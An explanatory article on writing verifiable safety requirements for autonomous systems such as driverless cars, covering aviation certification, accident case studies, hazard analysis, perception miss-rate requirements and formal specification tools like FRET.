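# Verifiable safety requirements for autonomous systems

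## Why safety verification depends on requirements

An autonomous system chooses its own actions towards a goal, with little human intervention, in an environment that nobody can fully predict. Examples include driverless cars, drones that inspect mines, and robots that inspect nuclear sites. Before such a system goes into service, its makers and usually a public authority have to decide whether it is safe enough, and to do that they need a statement of what the system must do. For many new kinds of system, nobody has written that statement, or the existing one is too vague to test.

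Engineers cannot test whether a car meets the requirement to "drive safely near pedestrians", because two of them could watch the same drive and disagree about whether it was safe. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) gives a more useful example, which requires the car to stop at least ten feet away when it sees a pedestrian. Engineers can measure that distance, but the rule doesn't specify how fast the car may be travelling or whether a person standing on the pavement counts. The *AEB VRU Test Protocol*, which the European car-safety rating programme Euro NCAP uses for emergency braking, specifies the conditions more precisely. In one of its scenarios, an adult runs from the far side of the road across the path of a car travelling forwards. Engineers can stage that scenario repeatedly and compare cars on it, but a good result shows little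 about how a car would perform in other scenarios.

A requirement states what a system must do or avoid, and under which conditions. A specification is a requirement written precisely enough, often in logic or mathematics, for a test or proof to determine whether the system meets it. Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements are right for its real use. A car that always stops ten feet from pedestrians passes verification against a ten-foot rule, but the rule fails validation if ten feet is too close on ice. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or authorised body that a system meets the requirements set for it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) describes certification as a legal assessment more than a scientific one. Certification relies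 on regulations and on standards, which are documents, usually written by expert panels, that explain how to prove compliance.

A system can meet its requirements and still be unsafe. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The aircraft's control logic let the ground spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft after landing, extend only if both main landing gears carried at least 6.3 tonnes or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. It allowed reverse thrust only under the load condition. Rules like these keep the devices from deploying in the air. The pilot, correcting for a crosswind, touched down on the right wheels first. The left wheels followed nine seconds and about 750 metres later, and until then neither device would work. The crew's decisions were the main cause, since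 they landed fast with a strong tailwind when they could still have gone around. But the control logic behaved as its designers intended and would have passed a test against the written conditions, because the flaw was in how those conditions defined "on the ground".

### Requirements in conventional aircraft software

Aviation has the most developed version of this approach. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes how engineers start from hazards to the whole aircraft, such as a fire in the cargo hold. They add or change systems to reduce each hazard, then look for new hazards that the added systems bring. They repeat this down through systems and subsystems until they reach components, such as software, whose internal design they no longer analyse for safety. For these components, they write requirements and demand that the implementation satisfy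 them.

DO-178B, the set of guidelines in force when Rushby wrote, lists 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 28 for the least critical class that has any. The guidelines call for developers to trace requirements to code and to tests. According to Moy, Ledinot and colleagues in *Testing or Formal Verification*, verification has to show that the executable program satisfies its requirements.

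One objective for the most critical aircraft software shows how closely requirements and code have to match. Developers must derive their tests from the requirements, yet those tests must also cover the code's branches to a fairly demanding degree. If the tests miss a branch, then probably either the requirements are too coarse to describe what the code does, or the code contains something that isn't required.

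This method has a good record. At the time of Rushby's paper, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. Rushby traces essentially all of the software failures in lesser accidents and incidents to improper requirements, and none to programming mistakes. The evidence is limited, because companies do not publish their internal data and outsiders have only incident reports and anecdotes, but the pattern fits the Warsaw case. Rushby distinguishes "correct" software, which meets its written requirements, from "perfect" software, which meets the requirements its developers should have written. Assurance work mostly checks correctness, but people judge a failure in service by what the requirements should have been.

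Conventional systems also have people around them who can make up for a gap in the requirements. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, point out that operators of airliners and nuclear plants can restrict the operating environment tightly and leave exceptional situations to humans. Certification is complicated and costly even then. (At Warsaw the crew could not override the logic, so this backstop was missing at the moment they needed it.)

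### What autonomy changes

Leahy and colleagues call a robot in an assembly plant automated rather than autonomous, even if it works without supervision, because the plant strictly controls what the robot can encounter and engineers can therefore predict its decisions. A driverless car operates in an open environment, which changes over time, sometimes abruptly, and may include people who want to cause harm. Requirements usually take the form "under these conditions, do this", and nobody can list all the conditions in an open environment. Developers can narrow the problem by declaring an operational design domain, meaning the road types, weather and speeds they designed the system for, but many unexpected situations can still arise within it.

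Learned components cause a different difficulty because their behaviour comes from training data. In a neural network that recognises pedestrians, no line of code corresponds to a requirement about pedestrians, so engineers cannot trace that requirement through the code to a test. Topcu and colleagues think engineers may be able to prove properties of a car's control module, but could verify a perception network only statistically. If the system goes on learning in service, it no longer exactly matches the system that engineers verified. They propose to verify provisionally and keep re-checking the assumptions after deployment.

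Many autonomous systems share control with a person and hand it over at particular moments. This adds failures that neither would produce alone, such as when it is unclear which one is in control. Requirements therefore have to cover the handover, including how much time the person gets to take over.

The largest change is probably in the duties that used to rest on human judgement. Fisher and colleagues start with the example of a person with a hammer, who knows the rules for using it and also knows when an emergency justifies breaking them. Drivers make the same kind of judgement, so the requirements for a driverless car have to include both the rules and the exceptions. It is usually right to stop at a red light, but occasionally it may be right to cross onto the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. The law does not always allow such exceptions. According to Fisher and colleagues,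 German drivers could not exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation. Topcu and colleagues add that requirements for driverless cars cannot rely on assumptions about human nature. A state that licenses a 16-year-old to drive assumes a certain maturity of judgement, which it cannot assume of software.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can happen when a written rule replaces that judgement. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and stopped with her underneath. About 0.05 seconds later it began to pull out of the traffic lane, dragging her 20 feet. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, identifies two faults. The software made a perception error by classifying a frontal impact as a side impact. Cruise had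 also programmed the car to pull over after a side impact. Koopman considers it a mistake, given how immature the technology was, to let the car move after any collision that might have involved a pedestrian.

The stated purpose of pulling over was to reach a "minimal risk condition", the stable, lower-risk state a system must reach when it cannot continue. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a longer analysis of the same accident, treats that term as relative at best. It recommends that the car not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone under the car. The outside investigators Cruise hired did not think a human driver would have made the same mistake. People know to check under the car after running someone over without being told, but the taxi's requirements had to specify this check and apparently did not.

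### Missing requirements as a bottleneck

*Assured Autonomy* contains the best-known statement of the general problem. It is a report for the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps computing researchers set their agenda. Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the effort with six co-organisers, and the US National Science Foundation funded it. They held three workshops, one in October 2019 to collect problems, one in February 2020 to look at existing research, and a last one to discuss draft findings. The 75 listed participants came mostly from universities and federal bodies such as NASA and the Department of Transportation, with a few from companies.

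Topcu and colleagues conclude that the lack of "actionable and unambiguous requirements" for new categories of autonomous system is "a significant bottleneck for verification". They do not define the two adjectives, but a requirement is presumably actionable if it leads to a test, a proof or a design decision, and unambiguous if different engineers would reach the same verdict from the same evidence. "Drive safely near pedestrians", for example, meets neither condition. The lack of such requirements would explain why formal methods, which are powerful tools for proving that a system has a given property, have had limited effect on autonomous systems. For driverless cars, Topcu and colleagues name missing specifications as a significant obstacle to realising the potential of formal methods. They compare agreed requirements with the shared datasets of machine learning, and hope such requirements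 would draw researchers and regulators to the same problems.

Four years later, a working group of the IEEE, the engineering professional body, examined why autonomous systems are so hard to verify. Leahy and eight colleagues, from universities, government laboratories and companies including Thales and Renault, attribute the difficulty to uncertainty and context. Uncertainty refers mainly to the limits of what designers know. Engineers often verify a system against a model of its surroundings, and they cannot model what they have not thought of. Context refers to the legal, ethical and social setting of a decision. For example, a care robot may correctly diagnose that a patient needs help, but it must also decide how to explain this to the patient, whether to encourage the patient to take part, and whom else to call. Designers used to settle such questions in advance, outside the verification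 process. When the system decides them itself, the requirements on its behaviour have to cover them.

The group calls precise, consistent and complete requirements a "necessary prerequisite" for verification. This is in tension with its own account of uncertainty, because requirements can hardly be complete for an environment that contains unknown unknowns. A more modest aim would be requirements that are complete for conditions stated in advance, and a rule for what the system does outside them.

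*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-day workshop with 30 participants in June 2024. It describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved and existing standards as a poor fit for systems that adapt, learn and operate in open environments. For systems that learn, it lists even "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as a property that is difficult to define. One of its examples suggests why. A car's software may mistake a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. A specification for the perception software would have to distinguish the picture from a real pedestrian in terms of camera data, and nobody has a definition of a pedestrian in those terms.

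Narrower tasks are more manageable. In one of the workshop's case studies, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris, covering details such as the contact location and the force applied. Software monitors caught faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. Even there, hardware limits caused problems for some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. Farrell and colleagues expect the field to have standardised terminology within ten years, but they expect languages for specifying what each component assumes and guarantees to take ten to twenty.

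Standards alone do not give developers good requirements. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) surveys the main standards for AI and autonomy, including ISO 21448 for road vehicles, UL 4600 for autonomous products and the EU AI Act. They all assume that someone has identified the hazards, derived requirements from them, chosen metrics and kept traceable evidence. A developer without good requirements can therefore follow the procedure and still not know what to test.

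This agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears, partly because the groups overlap. Michael Fisher of the University of Manchester, for example, attended one of the 2020 workshops, co-wrote the IEEE paper and took part in the 2024 meeting. None of the groups measured how much verification work the lack of requirements delays. Many of the participants also specialise in formal verification, so a missing specification is likely to trouble them more than it would a test driver, for instance. Rushby's findings on aircraft software are useful here because they are based on problems that occurred in service, although they concern conventional systems.

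### The case against fixing requirements early

There is a reasonable argument for leaving requirements loose while a technology is young. Rushby thinks the aviation guidelines work rather well, but also describes standards as slow-moving, conservative and a possible barrier to innovation. The airborne software guidelines appeared in 1982, with new versions in 1985, 1992 and 2012. That pace is workable for aircraft, whose generations are 10 or 20 years apart. Driverless cars change faster, and a requirement written around one year's sensors could oblige developers to keep using them after better ones appear. Topcu and colleagues want more requirements but share the concern. They warn that an assurance requirement that is too strong may keep the public safe today but stifle innovation and leave society exposed to later shocks, while one that is too weak puts people at risk now. They also note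 that complete assurance is impossible before deployment at scale, so some of what a good requirement should contain will become clear only once the cars are in use.

The other worry is that developers will aim for compliance rather than safety. Rushby observes that under a standard, the evidence only has to satisfy the standard. If the standard gives too little scrutiny to a danger specific to one system, the authority may still certify that system, and nobody may notice because the safety argument behind the standard is usually unwritten. Topcu and colleagues suggest that manufacturers who obtain liability waivers might "game" the rules. They also want regulators to avoid a certification process so burdensome that it shuts out small companies with good technology.

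These objections seem strongest against requirements that prescribe a particular design or method. Topcu and colleagues suggest standardising desirable properties at a high level of abstraction and leaving the implementation open. Rushby wants standards to explain the intent of each objective, so that a developer with a new technique could show that it serves the same purpose. Safety cases, in which the developer argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, allow even more freedom. But a test can seldom show whether a system has a property abstract enough to outlast a generation of technology. Somebody still has to work out what that property means for the cameras, planning software and brakes of a particular car.

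## From an overall safety goal to requirements for each component

Refinement turns a general requirement into more detailed ones. For a driverless car, it starts with a goal such as "do not injure pedestrians" and ends with figures that the camera, planning software and brake teams can each test against. Someone then has to show that a car whose parts meet those figures also meets the goal. The Warsaw accident was a failure of refinement, because the conditions on load and wheel speed did not fully capture what "on the ground" meant.

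The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more detailed guides to the process. It sets out eight stages, each of which contributes part of a safety case. York first issued SACE in 2022 and revised it in July 2026. SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", so developers have to supply a definition.

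### Hazard analysis

Under SACE, developers begin by describing where the system will work and what it will do there. If the description of an office lists only "doors", engineers may overlook that some are translucent and that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect them. The description for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs to list children and adults separately. But each added distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, and developers often learn only later which distinctions affect safety.

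They then identify the points in each operating scenario where the system has to make a decision. At each point, they list what might be true in the world, what the software might represent as true, and the options open to the system. In one worked example, a robot with an object in its path will hit the object if the software has missed it and the robot carries on. It will also hit the object if the software has detected it correctly but the robot carries on anyway, so better detection alone would not remove the hazard. A false detection can also be dangerous, since a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may cause a rear-end collision.

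The result is a list of hazardous scenarios, each made up of a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision. For example, a car approaches a roundabout, a cyclist is on the roundabout to its right, and the car enters. Hawkins and colleagues leave out any error in the software's representation of the world, because it is only one possible cause of the car's decision. The resulting requirement must keep the car from entering, whatever the cause.

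System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for hazards in the commands that pass between the parts of a system. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe: the controller does not give it, gives it when it causes harm, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the command "brake", these might be:

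- the car does not brake for a pedestrian;
- it brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind;
- it brakes too late;
- it releases the brakes before it has stopped.

The last step is to look for causes, which can include a late message or a wrong speed estimate as well as a broken part. This suits autonomous systems because many of their accidents involve parts that worked as designed. In the Cruise accident, for instance, the command to pull over was dangerous. An analyst who asked when pulling over could cause harm might have thought of a person under the car. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, suggest STPA as one way to derive safety and resilience requirements. They would start with the whole transport service, including roadside sensors and cloud systems, before assigning requirements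 to vehicles and their components.

### From hazards to a requirement on the whole car

The next stage of SACE turns the hazardous scenarios into requirements on behaviour that someone outside the system could observe. One example requires a car to keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle suddenly brakes. The requirement does not mention the car's own brakes, because nobody has yet decided what the braking system, the sensors and the choice of speed must each contribute. For the pedestrian hazard, the equivalent would be that the car shall stop before it reaches a pedestrian in its path.

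Developers then produce a design, give each part requirements that together should satisfy the requirement above them, and repeat this for each part's own parts. SACE calls each level a tier. In one typical architecture, the car is divided into sensing, control and actuation. Control is divided into perception, decision and planning, and perception into locating the car, detecting objects and predicting their movement. Developers have to work on the design and the requirements together. If a bought-in sensor can't meet its requirement, they have to add another component or change the design, then derive the requirements again.

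At each tier, developers have to justify that the new requirements preserve the intent of those in the tier above, not just record a link between them. Hawkins and colleagues warn of "semantic gaps", which tend to be wider in autonomous systems because a short top-level requirement can depend on a lot of unstated knowledge about the surroundings.

### A worked example: stopping for a pedestrian

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a pedestrian in its path. Half a second passes between the moment perception reports the pedestrian and the moment the brakes take full effect. The car then slows by 6 metres per second every second. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking rate *a*, the stopping distance is

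*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = (13.9 × 0.5) + (13.9²/12) ≈ 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres.

The perception system therefore has to report the pedestrian before the car comes within 23 metres. At that distance the car would stop with its bumper touching the pedestrian, so leaving a three-metre gap would raise the minimum to 26 metres.

The 23-metre figure depends on all the components, so engineers have to write down what each one may rely on and what it must deliver. The table shows one way to do this. Its split of the half-second delay is arbitrary.

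| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The pedestrian has been in the camera's view for at least ten frames | Reports the pedestrian while at least 23 m away |
| Planning | The report arrives at 23 m or more | Keeps the car to 50 km/h or less and commands full braking within 0.2 s of the report |
| Braking | The command arrives, and the road is dry and level | Reaches 6 m/s² within 0.3 s and holds it until the car stops |

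This shows where the example can fail. At 60 km/h the stopping distance is about 31 metres, so the car would hit the pedestrian even if perception met its requirement. A wet road breaks the assumption about braking. Perception also assumes a clear view of the pedestrian, which no component guarantees, because a parked van can hide someone until the car is much closer. If people may appear at 15 metres, the same formula gives a maximum speed of about 38 km/h, and planning needs a further requirement to slow down beside parked vehicles. SACE has a similar example in which a shuttle bus loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed because it needs less distance to stop.

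Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, went through the same steps for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at up to 60 km/h. They required the car to identify pedestrians at 50 metres, reasoning that comfortable braking slows it by about 20 km/h each second. At that rate, however, the car stops in three seconds and travels only 25 metres. The other 25 metres would cover a delay of 1.5 seconds before braking, but they don't mention one. Requiring 50 metres is cautious, but it could lead a developer to reject a detector that is good enough.

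### How often perception may miss

No detector is perfect, so the perception requirement also needs a permitted miss rate. Suppose the car meets a pedestrian in its path once in every ten hours of driving, and the safety goal allows missed detections to cause one collision in ten million hours. Perception may then miss one such pedestrian in a million. (These numbers are invented, but the calculation is a standard one.) The requirement could now read:

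*In daylight on dry, level roads, at speeds up to 50 km/h, when a pedestrian in the car's path has been in the camera's view for at least ten consecutive frames, perception shall report the pedestrian before the distance falls to 23 metres, in all but one in a million such encounters.*

A camera taking 30 frames a second needs a third of a second to capture ten frames, and the car travels 4.6 metres in that time. The pedestrian therefore has to be visible from about 28 metres.

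Developers usually measure a detector frame by frame, but multiplying the miss rates of individual frames doesn't give a reliable rate per encounter, because successive frames show the same person in the same clothes and the same light. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames would have a 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, chance of missing the same pedestrian in ten frames running. That would be 14 orders of magnitude better than the requirement. Now suppose the detector always misses one pedestrian in a hundred, perhaps because of an unusual posture or low sun, and never misses anyone else. Its miss rate per frame is still 1%, but its chance of missing a pedestrian in ten frames running is also 1%, which is 10,000 times worse than the requirement allows.

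Even a rare cause of misses can invalidate the calculation if it is shared across frames. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in every frame. These misses make up only a hundredth of the 1% miss rate per frame, so a developer looking at that rate would probably not notice them, but they are still 100 times more frequent than the requirement allows. Developers therefore have to count encounters with different people in different conditions, because thousands of frames of one person may amount to little more than a single trial.

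The same mistake can occur with sensors. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, both will miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million if their failures are independent, but fog may affect both. Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers not to assume independence and to base estimates of correlation on experimental data where they can.

Published requirements vary in how well they deal with this. Gauerhof and colleagues require the detector to miss any given object in no more than one frame in five, which at least applies to each pedestrian separately. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) limits runs of errors directly. In its lane-keeping example, perception must not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. *Safety Assurance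 of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) has a less clear requirement for stop signs, which calls for correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. If a tester pools the frames from all signs, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still pass.

False alarms need a limit as well. Paterson and colleagues allow false stop sign detections in less than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, a rate just under that limit would produce a false detection about every three seconds, so the requirement makes sense only if a later component filters out brief detections. That filter also delays true detections, and the delay must either fit within the half second or add to the stopping distance.

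### Why a learned component resists specification

A perception component receives only pixels, about 6.2 million numbers in a single high-definition video frame. These numbers change greatly when the same person turns round, opens an umbrella or walks into shade, so nobody has been able to define a pedestrian in terms of them, as a specification would require. Developers therefore use machine learning, with images labelled by people in place of a definition. Training produces a function that roughly reproduces the labels.

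Testers can check the detector against more labelled images. But without a requirement stated in terms of the input, they cannot prove that the detector is correct for all images or tell whether a set of test images is complete. They also cannot look for untested branches of code, as engineers do with aircraft software, because a neural network has no comparable branches. Researchers have tried to work around this by specifying proxies for what they want, such as performance relative to people, the content of the data, or the stability of the output.

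### Requirements based on human perception

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) takes human vision as the reference because the software is replacing a driver's eyes. If a change to an image does not affect what people recognise in it, it should not affect the software's output either. Testing this requires a way to measure change and a limit on how much change the software has to tolerate.

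Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and builds on existing formulas that predict how people judge image quality. A change that nobody can notice, or that improves the picture, scores 0, and heavier damage scores closer to 1. To find the limits, Hu and colleagues altered pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur, brightness and image compression. They recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and said whether it showed a car. Five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 judgements. The limit for each kind of change is the point at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the original pictures.

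For frost, the limit was 0.84. The resulting requirement is

accuracy on frosted images with a change of at most 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images.

Another version of the requirement doesn't need correct labels. The software's output for a changed picture must match its output for the original as reliably as it does under the slightest changes. For frost, this requirement applies up to 0.91.

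Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some shortfalls were small. ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.57% accuracy on the original images to 99.07% under frost, while one of the networks for smaller images fell from 99.5% to 94.1%. Passing requires 95% confidence that accuracy has not fallen at all, so a network whose accuracy was unchanged would still fail about 19 times in 20 because of sampling noise. The size of each shortfall is therefore more informative than the fact that no network passed.

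This seems the most promising of the three approaches for stating what perception should do, because the limit comes from measurements of people rather than an engineer's guess. The measurements also take fairly little time. Viewing the pictures for one kind of change took about 1,000 seconds in total, compared with a rough estimate of 600,000 seconds to label a training set.

But the requirement is relative, so a poor network can satisfy it. In one of the paper's examples, a network passes despite recognising only a third of the original pictures and a third of the altered ones. Developers would need a separate requirement for accuracy on clear images. The limits also depend on the pictures used. On a set with much lower resolution, the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment for its own cameras and for pedestrians. A viewing time of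 a fifth of a second may make the requirement too lenient, because drivers can look for longer. And since the requirement concerns average accuracy over many pictures, a network could meet it even if its remaining errors all fell on the same few people.

### Requirements on training and test data

If the data replace a specification, developers can write requirements for the data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe York's method for this in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS starts where SACE ends, once a learned component has its safety requirements.

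In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues start with the requirements on detection and false alarms and add that the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then translate all three into mean average precision, a measure machine-learning engineers use to combine missed objects, false detections and badly placed outlines in one score. The detector must score at least 0.90 and keep that score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.

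The requirements on the data follow from this. AMLAS sorts them under four headings:

- Relevance means that the images resemble what the car's own camera will record, and for a British car show signs found on British roads.
- Completeness means that they cover every feasible combination of the listed conditions.
- Accuracy means, for example, that the outline around each sign includes the parts that a branch is hiding.
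- Balance means that each type of sign appears equally often.

Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Six conditions with three or four levels each give 1,728 combinations, not counting different roads or types of sign, though some combinations will be impossible in practice. In the example, the developers find too few pictures with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. AMLAS also calls for a separate set of verification images, which the development team does not see while building the model. This set may deliberately contain more of the difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

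Gauerhof and colleagues checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, against requirements of this kind and found it unsuitable for their British pedestrian crossing. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and included no Pelican crossings, a common British type with traffic lights. They also lacked fog, running pedestrians, people with disabilities and people carrying umbrellas. In most images the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The detector they trained on JAAD had an average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, who are generally further away. They could not check the limit of one missed frame in five because they had no software to track detections from frame to frame.

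Data requirements can therefore show that a dataset is unfit before anyone relies on a detector trained with it, but they are less useful for showing that a dataset is good enough. All five completeness requirements in the crossing example specify a "sufficient" range of something, such as weather or pedestrians, and two engineers could disagree about what is sufficient just as they could about "drive safely". Even a dataset that meets every requirement does not guarantee how the trained network will behave. The single score in the stop-sign example is also a weakness, since an average of 0.90 can hide complete failure on an unusual kind of sign. Paterson and colleagues recognise that developers must show that the score implies the original requirements, but they describe how to do this only for the sign's position.

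Aviation is moving in a similar direction. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for planned steps that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The steps cover requirements, data management, training, and checks on both the trained model and the version that runs in the aircraft. Engineers can then trace a requirement to data, training decisions and test results instead of lines of code. EASA's March 2024 concept paper covered systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

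### Robustness to small changes

The property that researchers most often try to prove about neural networks avoids the definition of a pedestrian altogether. For a network *f* and a particular image *x*₀, it states that

for every image *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε, *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀).

Here ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ is the distance between two images, for instance the largest change in any one colour value, and ε is the largest distance allowed. No change to the image *x*₀ within this limit may alter the network's answer. This requirement is exact, and a proof of it covers every image within the limit, far more than anyone could test.

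Robustness of this kind is weak evidence of safety, because a network that answered "clear road" for every image would satisfy the requirement perfectly. The proof also applies only around the chosen images. If ε allows each colour value to change by two steps out of 255, nearly all the images covered look the same to a human viewer, whereas a pedestrian who turns sideways changes thousands of values by much more. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that robustness at individual points is not evidence that the whole system is robust. They also suspect that some safety-relevant properties of vision networks may be impossible to verify, and are more hopeful about verifying planning software.

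One improvement is to model a real condition instead of arbitrary changes in pixels. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool called DeepCert that adds artificial fog to each verification image and establishes how thick the fog can get before the classification changes. In their illustration, the stop-sign detector falls below its required score once the fog level exceeds 0.5. A developer could compare this level with the thickest fog in which the car is meant to drive, which makes the result much easier to connect to a hazard. The proof still depends on how accurately the model represents fog, and proofs of this kind do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

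### Whether the parts add up to the goal

In the braking example, part of the argument is open to proof. Let *E* stand for the conditions outside the car, such as a dry road and a pedestrian who is visible in time. The claim is that

*E* and the guarantees of perception, planning and braking together imply that the car stops in time.

Engineers can prove this with the formula for stopping distance if each component's assumption matches either a condition in *E* or another component's guarantee. They also need to check for circular assumptions, where two components' guarantees each depend on the other.

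Failure rates need more care, but adding them gives a safe upper limit when every part must work. If perception fails in at most six encounters in ten million, planning in one and braking in three, the chance that at least one of them fails cannot exceed ten in ten million, or one in a million, even if the failures share a cause. Multiplying the failure rates of parts that back each other up requires evidence that they fail independently.

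It is harder to show that the guarantees mean what we assume they mean. In the proof, "reports the pedestrian" refers to a person on the road, but the evidence for it is scores on labelled images. Leahy and colleagues note that perceiving a pedestrian, deciding to stop and carrying out the decision each involve a different kind of description. Verification may be feasible within any one kind, but moving between them is difficult, and Leahy and colleagues list the correctness and completeness of these refinements as a research problem.

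The lane-keeping study by Shahbeigi and colleagues shows how easily a chain of requirements can weaken. They begin with a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour for the whole system and work down to the neural network that detects lane markings. Using an assumed growth factor to allow for errors that persist from frame to frame, they calculate that the network must be right at least 97.3% of the time. They then set the requirement at 88.9%, which permits about four times as many errors. They attribute the difference to other safeguards in the design and to validation results, but don't show the calculation. Another requirement limits the network's mean squared error to "0.66 m", to match the limit of 0.66 metres on the car's estimated position. But mean squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres. Read literally, the requirement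 allows errors larger than the limit it is supposed to protect. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to later work, but readers can find these problems because the study is one of the few to publish the whole chain with numbers.

York's guidance relies mostly on expert review and simulation to catch such mistakes. In a simulation, engineers can give the car a perception component that only just meets its requirements and see whether the car still stops. This tests the numbers well, but only in the scenarios that someone has thought to simulate. York's guidance on verifying the individual parts is also unfinished. *Verification of requirements for SUDA elements*, a web page from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, covers the sensing, understanding, deciding and acting parts of a system. It lists the general approach as "To be determined", although more specific guidance exists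 for the first three parts.

*The missing link* (2021) proposes a template for the part of the safety case that connects the argument about the car to the argument about its perception component. It uses "hazardous misperception patterns" to separate the two. In the braking example, one pattern would be missing a pedestrian in the car's path in every frame until the distance is less than 23 metres. Specialists in vehicle dynamics can work out which patterns lead to a collision without knowing anything about neural networks, and the perception team then has to show that those patterns are rare enough. This approach suits the problem of shared causes because a pattern describes a whole sequence of frames.

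Even a correct chain of requirements covers only the hazards it starts from. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a design can satisfy every safety requirement and still be able to do something else dangerous. One of their examples is a shuttle bus that may drive too close to the footpath because its cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight. Developers could not have listed that hazard before choosing the cameras. SACE therefore has developers analyse each new level of design for failures, using prompts such as "part of", for a detector that finds only part of an object, and "erroneous but credible", for wrong information that looks plausible. They may then need to add requirements, change the design or tighter limit where the system may operate. If they change the design, they have to repeat the analysis, because the change may have introduced new hazards.

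## Stating requirements so that they can be checked

Refinement usually produces requirements in prose. To check them automatically, engineers translate them, often through a restricted form of English, into a logic whose formulas a computer can evaluate on a recording of a drive. The logic is fairly simple, and most of the work is deciding what the prose meant.

### From prose to structured English

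German law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely if it suddenly brakes. Suppose a developer interprets this rule using two numbers that it doesn't contain. The car must keep a gap of at least two seconds, measured as the distance to the vehicle in front divided by the car's own speed. Other drivers will sometimes cut in, so the car has six seconds to restore the gap.

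NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is a free program for writing such requirements in a restricted English called FRETish. The developer's rule might read:

*Whenever time_gap < 2 Car shall within 6 seconds satisfy time_gap >= 2*

The sentence consists of a condition, the component responsible, the word "shall", a timing and a response. It can also include a probability and a scope, such as a motorway mode. Only the component, "shall" and the response are required.

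A requirement that begins with "when" can be read in two ways. NASA gives the example of an autopilot that must change state "when" its sensor data is good, which could mean at every moment the data is good or only at the moment it becomes good. For a car that must sound a warning when the gap is short, the first reading means a continuous warning and the second a single beep. FRETish has different words for the two readings. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes how FRET also explains each requirement in words and a diagram, and lets the person writing it simulate it.

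FRET then generates the logical formula. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022) proved that this step is correct, meaning that a sequence of events satisfies the formula exactly when it satisfies the FRETish sentence. The remaining risk is that people may make mistakes when they translate ordinary prose into FRETish.

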